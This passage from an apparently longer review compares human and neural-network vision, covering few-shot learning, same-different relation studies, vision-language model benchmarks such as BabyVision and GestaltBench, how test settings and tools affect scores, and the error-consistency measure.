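The networks had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for what adults know about objects. Huber and colleagues kept the seven people who started at chance and clearly improved. For the networks, they used the best round, because some networks got worse towards the end.

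| Accuracy (%) | Training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Three older networks | 92.3 | 74.6 |
| Three newer networks | 96.3 | 83.1 |

With 36 labelled pictures, the networks learned about as much as people did, or more. Networks that already have general visual training don't need the thousands of examples they are usually said to need. Excluding five people who hadn't clearly learned can't explain this result, because it can only have raised the human score. Using each network's best round raised the networks' scores, though probably not by much.

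People and networks did differ in how they learned. Huber and colleagues subtracted accuracy on new pictures from accuracy on training pictures and averaged the difference over the rounds in which learning took place. The average difference was 0.2 percentage points for people and between 5 and 26 for the networks. They conclude that people form general ideas of the categories immediately, whereas networks first learn details of the particular pictures and generalise later.

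People's small gap between training and new pictures could also come from remembering less. That was the case at least by the end, when they were no better than the older networks on new pictures and much worse on the training pictures. A person who gets a 300-millisecond look at each of 36 lumpy objects has little chance to memorise them. Testing people who may study the training pictures for as long as they like would help separate the two explanations.

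The experiment matches humans and networks only on the last step of learning. The adults already had decades of visual experience, and the networks had already been trained on more than a million labelled photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't show which side would learn faster from scratch, and it doesn't contradict the studies of children.

### What retraining can prove

When a network fails a test and then passes after more training, people disagree about what the failure meant. The three main explanations make different predictions.

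| What was wrong | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The test hid an ability that the network had | The score rises when the tester changes the input or the answer format and leaves the network's learned features alone |
| The network lacked experience that people have | The right training also helps with distortions that it didn't include, and people without the experience struggle too |
| The network lacked a general ability | Training helps only with the distortions it included, while people cope with new ones at first sight, even as children |

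In 2018 the same laboratory published evidence for two of these. The distortion study pointed to a missing ability, and concluded that nobody can train a network on every possible distortion because there is no end to them. The texture study pointed to missing experience, and attributed the problem to ImageNet rather than to the network's design. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) takes a similar position on training data in its title.

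Later results have weakened the strongest version of the view that networks lack the ability, which is that they can handle only what they had trained on. The best networks beat people on half of LAION-C, where they should have failed if that were true. The photographs-only version of CLIP supports the view, because training on 57 million photographs did not teach it to recognize drawings as well as training on a mix of images does. The blurring experiment shows that at least some of the preference for texture was not due to a missing ability. Because the explanation differs from one failure to the next, a general verdict on "retraining" isn't worth much.

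How much of the network was retrained also matters. Giving a network a new output layer, as Kul and Wills did for ObjectNet, mostly teaches it a new list of answers and leaves its visual features unchanged. Training all the weights on hundreds of thousands of distorted pictures can give it new features. A report should state which weights changed, how many pictures were used and whether any had a distortion that was also used in the test.

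A tester can design the experiment to show what a failure means. Before any training, the tester runs the network on versions of the pictures that are blurred or otherwise altered to resemble what the eye receives. The tester then trains the network on some distortions and holds out others, deciding which before seeing any scores. A group of people trains on the same pictures with the same feedback, and both the people and the network are tested on the held-out distortions. None of the distortion studies described here trained people in this way, so it is unknown whether practice with one kind of noise helps people with another.

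Whether a network can handle distortions it wasn't trained on matters more for some uses than others. A factory that inspects parts with one camera under one lamp can train a network on that camera's noise, so it doesn't need to know how the network would do without that training. The maker of a self-driving car can't collect examples of everything that might blow across a road, so the relevant score is the one on distortions left out of training.

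## A worked case on telling same from different

For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether networks can tell if two shapes in a picture are the same. They have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they trained their networks differently. Matthew Ricci, who worked on one of the studies, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that this is about the simplest question one can ask about a picture without asking about its features. Two blue triangles are the same, as are two red circles, so a network can't pass the test by learning what triangles or circles look like.

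### Twenty-three puzzles

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles. In each puzzle, a hidden rule separates two classes of black-and-white drawings made of random closed outlines. In problem 1, the two shapes in each drawing are identical in one class and different in the other. Other rules concern position, such as whether a small shape lies inside a large one. A computer program can generate as many new drawings as a tester needs.

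Twenty students sorted the drawings one at a time and found out after each whether they were right. Earlier drawings stayed on the screen, grouped by class. Seven correct answers in a row counted as learning the rule, and 35 drawings without such a run counted as failure. The students succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, after an average of about six drawings. That average leaves out the 63 failures. The number of successes may also be slightly too high, because someone who only guessed would have about an 11% chance of getting seven in a row right within 35 drawings.

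The team gave the same puzzles to an older kind of learning program than a deep network. The program used measurements the team had chosen, such as the number of black pixels in part of the drawing. The table shows its error rates after 10,000 examples; guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

| Puzzle | Students who failed (of 20) | Average drawings needed by the rest | Program's errors, simplest measurements | Program's errors, richest measurements |
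|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: identical shapes | 1 | 3.3 | 43% | 2% |
| 16: pairs mirrored or only shifted | 9 | 12.5 | 30% | 0% |
| 20: one shape mirrors the other | 1 | 6.1 | 42% | 30% |
| 21: same after moving, resizing and turning | 7 | 13.1 | 49% | 50% |

Changing the measurements raised the program's accuracy on problem 1 from near chance to nearly perfect. The program made no errors on problem 16, which nine of the students failed to solve, because the richest measurements happened to reveal symmetry. The program could also use shortcuts. In problem 8, where the rule is whether one shape encloses the other, a measure of how widely the black pixels are spread gives an error rate of only 9%.

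With about 20 examples, however, the program still performed at chance on every puzzle. The study thus showed that people learned most of these rules from far fewer examples than this program needed, but it did not test deep networks.

### A million examples

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested nine small convolutional networks on the same puzzles. The networks had two to six convolutional layers and were trained from random weights on a million drawings per puzzle. The networks learned many of the position rules well but did worse on the rules about sameness. On problems 7 and 20, even the best network scored little better than chance. Students who learned these two rules had needed about six drawings.

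The program from 2011 had answered 76% and 70% correctly on the same two problems, using a hundredth as many examples as the networks. It may have used shortcuts, but the drawings evidently contained usable information that the networks hadn't learned.

The puzzles differ in appearance as well as in their rules, so Kim and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in which only the question changed. Each picture contained two small squares filled with random black and white pixels. One network had to judge whether the squares were identical, and another whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The position question was easy at every picture size, but the sameness question became much harder as the pictures grew. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs on the sameness question never got beyond guessing.

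Making the squares themselves larger had no such effect. Squares three pixels wide allow 512 different patterns and squares seven pixels wide allow more than 500 trillion, so networks that memorised patterns should have failed on the larger squares. Enlarging the picture increases the number of positions the squares can take relative to each other. For squares four pixels wide, that number rises from about 1,400 in a picture 30 pixels wide to about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that the networks learned a separate comparison for each arrangement, which requires more learning as the number of arrangements grows.

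They then put each square in its own picture, fed the two pictures through two copies of the same network, and combined the results at the end. This version learned the task at every picture size.

Firestone relied on this study for the one failure he accepted as real after applying his three rules, and he noted that ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He reported that all nine networks were at or near chance on sameness, which is broader than what Kim and colleagues found for the 23 puzzles. He also contrasted the six examples people needed with the million given to the networks. But the students had at least 18 years of visual experience, while the networks had no training before the experiment. The evidence supported only the narrower claim that small convolutional networks that start from random weights can fail to learn some rules about sameness even from a million drawings.

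### A larger network with a head start

Funke and colleagues used the same 23 puzzles to test a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it separately for each puzzle on 28,000 drawings, about one thirty-sixth as many as Kim's networks had. It scored above 90% on every puzzle, including those about sameness.

The new network was larger and had already been trained on ImageNet photographs, and either difference could explain the improvement. The team therefore also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights. It was only slightly less accurate than the pretrained network on almost all the position puzzles, but the gap was larger on the sameness puzzles. Training on photographs had therefore helped with sameness in particular, although ImageNet labels don't indicate whether two objects match. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, but *Solving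 the same-different task with convolutional neural networks* (2021) found that these made only a marginal difference.

When Funke and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 drawings, the network again did worse on sameness than on position. They argue that this isn't evidence of a difference between networks and human vision, because people take the test after a lifetime of visual experience. A human visual system that had to learn both kinds of puzzle from scratch might also do worse on sameness.

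That is a good reason not to compare 1,000 drawings with the students' six. But long experience may not be essential. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which newly hatched ducklings learned the idea of sameness from a single example, which shows that long visual experience isn't the only way to learn it quickly. The experiment doesn't show that the network's design is at fault, because evolution may have given ducklings what a network has to get from training.

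In a footnote, Firestone called an early version of Funke's result an inefficient brute-force solution. It was inefficient compared with the students, but it needed far fewer drawings than the networks on which he had based his conclusion. The claim that networks without feedback can't learn these puzzles could no longer be defended.

### Does the task need feedback?

Kim and colleagues had also suggested that feedback in the brain, from later visual areas to earlier ones, may be the key to judging sameness. Such feedback may help people to separate objects, attend to each in turn and hold one in memory while looking at the other. The networks in the study had no feedback and struggled until the researchers separated the objects for them.

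The network that received the squares separately had no feedback either. Its success showed that separating the objects makes the task easier, and feedback is one way to separate them. Funke and colleagues raise further objections:

- A task that is hard for a network to learn may be hard for a brain to learn too.
- Brains and networks differ in many ways besides feedback, and any of these could explain the gap.
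- Small changes to a network's size or training can make a task much easier to learn.
- A mechanism that helps one network isn't thereby necessary for every system.

Their own result supports the last two points, since ResNet-50 solved the puzzles in a single pass.

*Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* reports that electrical activity recorded from volunteers' scalps differed between sameness and position tasks. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that feedback supports attention and memory. If they are right, people use feedback to judge sameness, but a network might still be able to judge it without feedback.

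### The same rule in different drawings

Funke's network was trained and tested on drawings from the same program. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), Puebla and Bowers kept the rule and the general kind of network but tested the networks on shapes drawn in other ways. The networks did well on new drawings that closely matched the training drawings pixel by pixel, but their accuracy could fall to chance when the style differed, even subtly.

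Training the networks on a wide range of drawing styles didn't solve the problem, and neither did training them on the test style with a different question. In the second case, the networks had already seen pictures of the kind used in the test, so unfamiliar pictures alone can't explain the failure. The networks had learned to judge sameness in some drawing styles without learning a rule that carried over to others.

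Puebla and Bowers (2024) report that feeding each object into its own copy of a network, as Kim and colleagues had done, only somewhat improved accuracy on unfamiliar drawings. Separating the objects had made the rule easy to learn for one kind of picture, but it didn't ensure that the network could apply the rule to another kind.

The 2022 study concluded that same-different relations were beyond current convolutional networks. Its results were good evidence about the networks and training methods it tried, but it did not test other kinds of pretraining.

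### Training with captions

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Each started from random weights, from ImageNet training or from CLIP training on captioned web pictures. They fine-tuned the networks on 6,400 pictures of one kind, varying which kind they used, and tested them on four kinds. The objects in the test pictures were always new.

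The first four rows of the table show the vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, and the last row shows a ResNet-50 pretrained the same way. Each score is the median of five training runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Line shapes (%) | Handwritten characters (%) | Coloured shapes (%) | Photographed objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line shapes | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
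| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Line shapes (ResNet-50) | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |

The first four rows have the same design, earlier training and number of examples. A tester who fine-tuned the transformer on photographed objects would find it at chance on line shapes and might conclude that it had no general idea of sameness, whereas a tester who fine-tuned it on line shapes would find it almost perfect on everything.

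Two pictures of the same object match in colour and texture as well as in shape, so a network can learn to compare colour and texture and ignore the outline. It can't do this with line shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues tested for this by showing the transformer pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. It called 89% of these pairs "same" after fine-tuning on coloured shapes, but only 2% after fine-tuning on plain grey versions.

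The scores of exactly 50% may also overstate the failure. A network that gives one answer for every picture gets 50%, even if its internal scores are higher for matching pairs than for different ones. Tartaglini and colleagues found that a badly placed cut-off between "same" and "different" explained some but not all of the poor results.

Earlier training mattered too. Neither design did better than chance on line shapes when it started from random weights, even after fine-tuning on other line shapes. With CLIP training, even a simple classifier added to the transformer's unchanged features was 80% to 100% accurate, depending on the kind of picture. The features therefore contained much of the information needed to judge sameness before the transformer had trained on the task. CLIP had learned from more, and more varied, pictures than the ImageNet-trained networks, and its captions may have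 included phrases such as "two of". The experiment can't separate these possible explanations for CLIP's advantage.

In most of these tests, "same" meant identical in every pixel, so a network could in principle have compared small patches instead of whole objects. The team also used realistic scenes of two objects on a table, turned at different angles and in different light, so matching pixels wouldn't have been enough. The CLIP transformers got 80–90% of these right without further training, although the scenes used only 16 objects.

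These results contradict the view that networks can't learn a general rule about sameness. They contradict the 2022 study less directly, because the main tests used new sets of pictures and the best network was a transformer, not a convolutional network. The convolutional ResNet-50 did worse, though its 82–87% on unfamiliar pictures is well above chance. The transformer's success wasn't fully reliable, as one of its five runs on line shapes generalised much less well than the others.

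The transformer has no feedback, so even a same-different rule that carries over to new kinds of picture doesn't require feedback. However, a transformer can relate any two parts of a picture from its first layer, which may serve some of the functions that Kim and colleagues attributed to attention in the brain.

People still learn from far fewer examples. Tartaglini and colleagues cite research in which infants under a year old needed fewer than ten examples to apply the relation to new objects. The networks in their study were trained on 6,400 pictures in addition to their earlier training. The study reports no human scores on its own pictures, so it can't show whether the best network is more accurate than people.

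*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) returns to the older convolutional design but uses meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Networks trained this way learned the relation, which is further evidence that the earlier failures of convolutional networks came at least partly from how researchers had trained them.

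### Giving the puzzles to a vision-language model

The networks in these studies learned the task by adjusting their weights over thousands or millions of pictures, while the students saw at most 35 drawings per puzzle. The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 allow a closer match to the students' conditions, because they can use examples in a prompt without changing their weights. A tester could repeat Fleuret's procedure almost exactly, showing one drawing at a time, giving the correct answer and keeping the earlier drawings in view. The tester should also write new rules, because the original puzzles and their solutions have been public since 2011 and may be in a model's training data.

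Asking a model "Are these two shapes the same?" would be a different test, because the question states the rule that the students had to discover. A model might answer it perfectly and still fail to identify sameness as the difference between two groups of drawings. It would be fair to compare its answers with those of people asked the same question, but not with the students' average of six drawings.

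In a more complicated task, it is also hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a failure to see sameness. For example, if a model gives the wrong number when asked Su and colleagues' question about counting rings of the same colour, it may have misjudged the colours, lost count or both. Showing it only two rings at a time would test its colour judgement without requiring it to count.

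## Testing models that take instructions in words

Adults average 94.1% on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles like those in children's workbooks. When Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced the test in *Baby Vision*, the best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Later that year, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* listed scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Moonshot's own model, Kimi K3. All three already have successors, so the newest models may now match the adult average.

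The later models, however, could write and run Python programs while they worked on a picture. Chen and colleagues don't mention giving the adults any such help. They ran the earlier models with the developers' default settings, except that they increased the amount of reasoning. The 41-point rise therefore reflects both better models and different test conditions.

A vision-language model takes its task in words, so testers do not have to retrain it. This avoids the arguments about fine-tuning that recurred in the same-different studies. But testers do have to choose the wording of the question, the form of the answer, the size of the image, the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts and the tools, and any of these choices can change the score.

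### The settings behind a score

Developers often try more than one wording of a prompt. On MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, Alibaba's Qwen team gave its own Qwen3.8-27B one fixed prompt but, for each rival, reported the higher of the scores from two prompts. This favors the rivals, because the higher of two scores is partly luck. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores on BabyVision had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across runs. With that much variation, reporting the higher score from two equally good prompts would add about 1.5 points on average.

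The answer format can reveal tendencies that another format would hide. *APPCON-BENCH* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) asked people and models to pick all the objects, out of six, that were made of the same material as a reference object. At most two were correct, but the models tended to pick too many, which a test asking for exactly one object would not have shown.

Image size matters when the answer depends on fine detail. For this reason, *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pictures at least 2,048 pixels wide and high. But many services shrink large pictures before the model processes them, which can blur away lines that the model needs to trace. A report should therefore give the size of the picture the model received as well as the size of the original.

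Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can allow more or less of it. On BabyVision, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% in its reasoning version and 19.5% in the version that answers directly. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allowed 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) per response, while Qwen recommends leaving room for 262,144 tokens of reasoning on long tasks. A model whose reasoning counts towards a tight limit can run out of tokens before it answers, much as a person can run out of time.

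Studies should also state the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Moonshot AI scored ZeroBench, another visual test, on five attempts, which can raise a model's score just as HumanSightBench's three attempts can. People who get one try at each question should be compared with the model's average score, or be given five tries too.

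### What a programming tool adds

Chen's team collected about 100 example puzzles, guided by textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar pictures. The final 388 questions include finding the odd one out, following one line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and working out how a folded sheet of paper will look. Two experts had to agree on every answer. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all the questions.

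A model with a programming tool can crop and enlarge part of a picture, compare the colours of individual pixels, or run a path-finding program on a maze. Qwen tested two of its models both ways:

| BabyVision score (%) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |

The tool widens the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.7-Plus from one point to 15, because Qwen3.8-27B answers about 77 more questions correctly with it and Qwen3.7-Plus only about 22 more. Since the benefit varies between models, subtracting a fixed amount from Claude Fable 5's 90.5% would not show how well that model does without the tool.

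Better models also account for much of the rise since January. Qwen3.6-27B, the same size as Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 28.9% without the tool. Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The BabyVision questions are public, and Chen's team made 1,400 training questions by the same procedure to study the effects of training. A model trained on such puzzles may improve at them more than at seeing in general.

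Whether the tool is fair depends on the claim. For someone who wants software that solves visual puzzles, the score with Python is the relevant one. For a claim about visual perception, letting the model enlarge part of a picture seems reasonable, since a person can lean closer to the screen. A path-finding program is different because it solves the maze for the model. Software could help adults too. They got only 80% on the questions about finding identical pictures, and an image editor that laid one picture over another would probably have raised that. The model scored 90.5% with an aid that the adults apparently lacked, and the adults still scored higher, at 94.1%.

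Readers can easily miss the difference. For one of its models, Alibaba Cloud lists a BabyVision score in its main table and explains in a footnote that the model used the tool.

### How old is the child?

*Baby Vision* also compares models with children. Eighty children from one school took part, 20 each at the ages of three, six, ten and twelve, and they had 45 minutes to answer 20 of the 388 questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did better than the average three-year-old but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. That gap amounts to only four of the 20 questions, so a different selection could have changed it considerably. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.5% covers all 388 questions, so it can't be converted into an equivalent age.

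KidVis has the opposite weakness, with many questions and very few children. Its ten tasks, such as reading clocks, fitting jigsaw pieces and finding hidden shapes, have 50 multiple-choice questions each. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3%. Of the 20 models, GPT-5 did best with 67.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.5%.

Wang and colleagues call the children's score a physiological baseline, but three children are too few to tell how much six-year-olds differ or whether these three were typical. This doesn't matter much for the comparison with GPT-5, because the gap is 28 points, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scored 90%. GPT-5 is also several generations old, and the gap on BabyVision shrank from 44 points to under four within a year, so the KidVis figures are poor evidence about current models.

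### Words hidden in a park

Gestalt psychology studies how people combine separate parts into a whole, as when dots in a ring look like a circle. Pu and colleagues built GestaltBench to test models for this ability. One picture shows a park bench with white ornaments on it that together spell "Faith". GPT-4o found the word, but GLM-5V-Turbo described seven ornate white objects that looked like chess pieces.

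The test has 2,813 such pictures in 12 families, and 11 models answered all of them. Seven people each answered 60 questions, so the human score for each family comes from only 35 answers. On average across the families, people scored 66.4% and the best model, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.7%. The table shows some of the families, with the best score any of the 11 models reached on each.

| Family | People (%) | Best model (%) |
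|---|---|---|
| Animals in black and white patches | 71.4 | 88.2 |
| Mirrored text | 37.1 | 78.5 |
| Chinese text with some strokes covered | 62.9 | 78.1 |
| Phrases split between letters and their shadows | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Animals drawn with typed characters | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Phrases hidden in scenes | 88.6 | 17.5 |
| Single words hidden in scenes | 82.9 | 8.4 |
| Animals hidden in scenes | 80.0 | 5.0 |

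The best model beat the human average in four families, though its lead on shadows was only about one point. In the families with hidden words, phrases and animals, people led by at least 71 points. Before the test, the team removed pictures whose targets people couldn't recognise. This filter favours people, but it is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

People and models had different instructions in this main comparison, so Pu and colleagues gave three models one of the 60-question forms with the same questions and scoring rules that people had. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%, while the two people who had taken that form averaged 66.7%. All three models were within three points of their averages in the main test, so the wording hardly mattered for them. Two people is a small sample, but they led the best model by 37 points, a gap large enough that people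 would still lead if these two were well above average.

The other settings may have mattered more. For the hidden words, the prompt told the models to view the picture as if from a distance or while squinting. A person can do that, but the models couldn't change the picture they received because Pu and colleagues allowed them no tools. Wolff and colleagues got older networks to rely more on shape just by blurring the test pictures. Sending each model a small or blurred copy along with the original would test whether it can read the hidden words when given the view a person gets by squinting.

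The limit of 1,024 tokens may handicap models that reason at length. GPT-4o recognised 47.4% of the animals drawn with typed characters, while the much newer GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9%. Pu and colleagues infer that this kind of perception doesn't automatically improve as models do. They may be right, but GPT-5.5 may also have run out of tokens before answering on the harder pictures. It did as well as GPT-4o on ordinary animal photographs under the same limit, so the limit can't have stopped it from answering in general. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the limit caused the low score.

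A model's score on a visual task can also depend on the language of the text it has to read. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each read all 107 mirrored English sentences correctly and none of the 107 mirrored Chinese phrases. A tester who had used only one of the two languages would have reported either perfect performance or complete failure.

### Judging what things are made of

AppCon-Bench tests whether an observer can recognise a material, such as a dull metal, when the lighting or the object's shape changes. The pictures are computer-generated, so the team could change the lighting and the shape separately. The team recruited 420 people online, 84 for each of five tasks, and collected seven human answers for each of 3,000 trials.

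| Accuracy (%) | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects matches the reference? | 80.2 | 77.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| The same, when only the lighting differs | 77.3 | 79.9 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| The same, when only the shape differs | 83.1 | 74.1 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Which of three objects matches? (with extra pictures for context) | 63.7 | 59.5 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Are these two objects made of the same material? | 63.3 | 71.2 (Gemma-4-31B) |

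People's overall lead in matching comes entirely from trials in which the shape changed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues found the same pattern in all three tasks in which observers chose one match.

The models' win on the last question is less secure. One older model, the 34-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.6, got only 24.5% on this yes-or-no question and agreed with people no more often than chance. If it gave nearly the same answer every time, a program that always gave the opposite answer would have scored about 75%, more than people or any model. This is only a suspicion, because LLaVA may instead have given answers that the team couldn't score. Reporting accuracy separately for matching and non-matching pairs would show whether the better models judged materials more accurately or just leaned towards the more common answer.

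The 12 models include none of the leading closed models, so they can't represent the strongest ones. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and have 7 to 38 billion weights. Qwen3.8-27B is strong for its size, but it scored about five points below Claude Fable 5 on BabyVision when both had a programming tool. People led Qwen3.8-27B by only three or four points on the matching tasks in the table, so a larger model may already have passed them.

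### When a setup becomes outside help

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive coloured-grid puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover by making moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) released the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

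Which model appears to be ahead also depends on the setup. Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. This is nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra's score under the same conditions, but 21 points below Astra's adapted score.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 99.9% for an older model in the series, which used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The older model's score probably depended on a favourable setup too, unless GPT-6.2 Astra is much worse at these puzzles than its predecessor.

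An adaptation is a fair accommodation if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, but it is outside help if it does part of the task or reveals knowledge the solver was supposed to discover. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to ask what a person doing the same task would be given.

| Change to the model's setup | What a person would have | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets the grid in a format it can read accurately | A clear screen | Accommodation |
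| Its earlier moves and reasoning stay available | Memory of the game so far | Accommodation |
| It can write notes to itself | Pencil and paper, if the tester allows them | Fair if people may take notes |
| It can write programs that search for a solution | Usually nothing similar | Fair only for a claim about the model with its tools |
| The prompt contains hints from someone who knows the puzzles | Nothing, since finding the rules is the task | Outside help |
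| The tester keeps the best of several complete runs | One first attempt | Outside help, unless people get the same |

The clearest case of an unfair comparison is testing a model that loses its reasoning after each move. A psychologist would not treat a person's score as a measure of reasoning if that person forgot after each move why they had made it. Letting the model keep its reasoning only gives it the memory that every human player has.

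The format of the input can change what a test measures. In Mitchell's study of grid puzzles, models did much better when they received the grids as rows of numbers than when they received pictures. Giving them numbers is fair if the claim is about discovering rules, but the result is then almost no evidence about vision.

Even a setup without any hints can become fitted to the test if its designers keep adjusting it while watching the score on the same puzzles. They can avoid this by developing the setup on one set of puzzles, fixing it, and then running it once on puzzles the designers have never seen. Trying the adapted setup on other developers' models would also help. If all of them improve, the standard setup was probably making the task unnecessarily hard for them.

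The standard score of 70.3% and the adapted score of 100% are both worth reporting. The standard score is better for ranking models because they all took the test under the same conditions. The adapted score is closer to what Firestone would want before anyone concluded that the model lacks an ability. Calling the 100% human-level also requires a score from people who had equivalent help.

### Failing to see and failing to say

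A wrong answer in words can mean that the model didn't see something or that it couldn't express what it saw. Chen and colleagues argue for a version of the second explanation, in which models turn shapes into verbal descriptions and lose detail because the exact curve of a line is hard to describe. In one puzzle, tangled lines connected three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described each route in words and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

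That example fits their explanation, but a model's written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached its answer. Qwen3-VL also did slightly better when it reasoned in words than when it answered directly, which does not fit the explanation well.

The team then adapted 280 of the questions so that three image-generating models could answer by drawing on the picture. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3% right. None of them solved any mazes, whereas Gemini 3 Pro Preview had solved 30% of the mazes in words. These scores suggest, but only weakly, that putting things into words was not the main obstacle, because these were different models and drawing a clean path through a maze without spoiling the picture is difficult in itself. No people took the drawing test, and Chen and colleagues warn against comparing its scores directly with the others.

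Pu and colleagues ran a better test of the question, although their purpose was to design a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Each of 16 challenges named a target, such as a zebra, and showed nine pictures. The observer had to select every picture that contained the target, without having to describe anything or come up with a name.

| Challenges solved completely (%) | Seven people | Three models |
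|---|---|---|
| Animals in black and white patches | 57.1 | 83.3 |
| Animals drawn with typed characters | 78.6 | 0 |
| Words hidden in scenes | 96.4 | 0 |
| Animals hidden in scenes | 32.1 | 0 |

An observer had to get all nine pictures right to solve a challenge. This rule is harsh because someone who judges each picture correctly 95% of the time will solve only 63% of the challenges. It may be one reason people solved so few challenges with hidden animals, although they had named 80% of such animals in the main test.

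The rule doesn't explain the models' zeros, however. Pu and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, F1, which is high when an observer selects most of the right pictures and few wrong ones. People scored 0.90. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.48, below the 0.50 they would have earned by selecting all nine pictures every time. These three models evidently couldn't find the hidden words and animals even when told what to look for, which suggests that they failed to see them, at least without tools and at the image size they received.

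Some failures don't clearly fit either explanation. In KidVis, models that had to count the legs of a five-legged cat often answered four. They could express the number five, so either they missed the extra leg or they relied on their knowledge of cats over what they had seen. In GestaltBench, models also have to name real people shown in abstract portraits. No model got more than 7.9% right, and several got none. A model trained by its developer not to identify real people would score zero on these portraits, however well it recognised the people in them.

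A tester with access to a model's weights can look for the information by training a simple classifier on the model's unchanged visual features, as Tartaglini and colleagues did with CLIP. If the classifier can find the hidden word in a vision-language model's features but the model can't name it, the visual part of the model has encoded the word and the failure occurs at a later stage. If the classifier also fails, the information was probably lost earlier, and a better prompt is unlikely to recover it.

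## Checking whether equal scores hide different errors

Two observers who each recognise 95 of 100 pictures may fail on the same five pictures or on five different ones, and their accuracy is the same either way. A tester who has kept every answer can tell these cases apart with a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call error consistency. It is how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict:

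error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies p and q, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. A result of 1 means the two fail on the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. A negative result means they tend to fail on different images.

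Annotator A1 and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of 1,500 ImageNet photographs and both wrong on 30. A1's accuracy was 0.949 and GoogLeNet's was 0.932.

- Observed agreement: (1,352 + 30) / 1,500 = 0.921
- Expected agreement: 0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068 = 0.888
- Error consistency: (0.921 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.30

If A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about five of the same photographs instead of 30. Some photographs were therefore hard for both, but most of each one's errors were not shared. With 1,500 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for Cohen's kappa runs from about 0.2 to 0.4.

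Wrong labels can raise the figure, because naming the real object then counts as an error for both the human and the network. The contest's organisers found five wrong labels in this sample. If all five were among the 30 shared errors, leaving them out would lower the figure to 0.26.

### Why plain agreement misleads

Unlike error consistency, the share of pictures that a person and a network label the same way rises with accuracy even when their errors are unrelated. Two observers with unrelated errors will both give the correct label for 36% of pictures if each is right 60% of the time, and for 90% if each is right 95% of the time. Their error consistency is 0 in both cases.

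The share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong has the same problem. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reported both measures for its 52 networks, averaged over the 17 sets of altered pictures.

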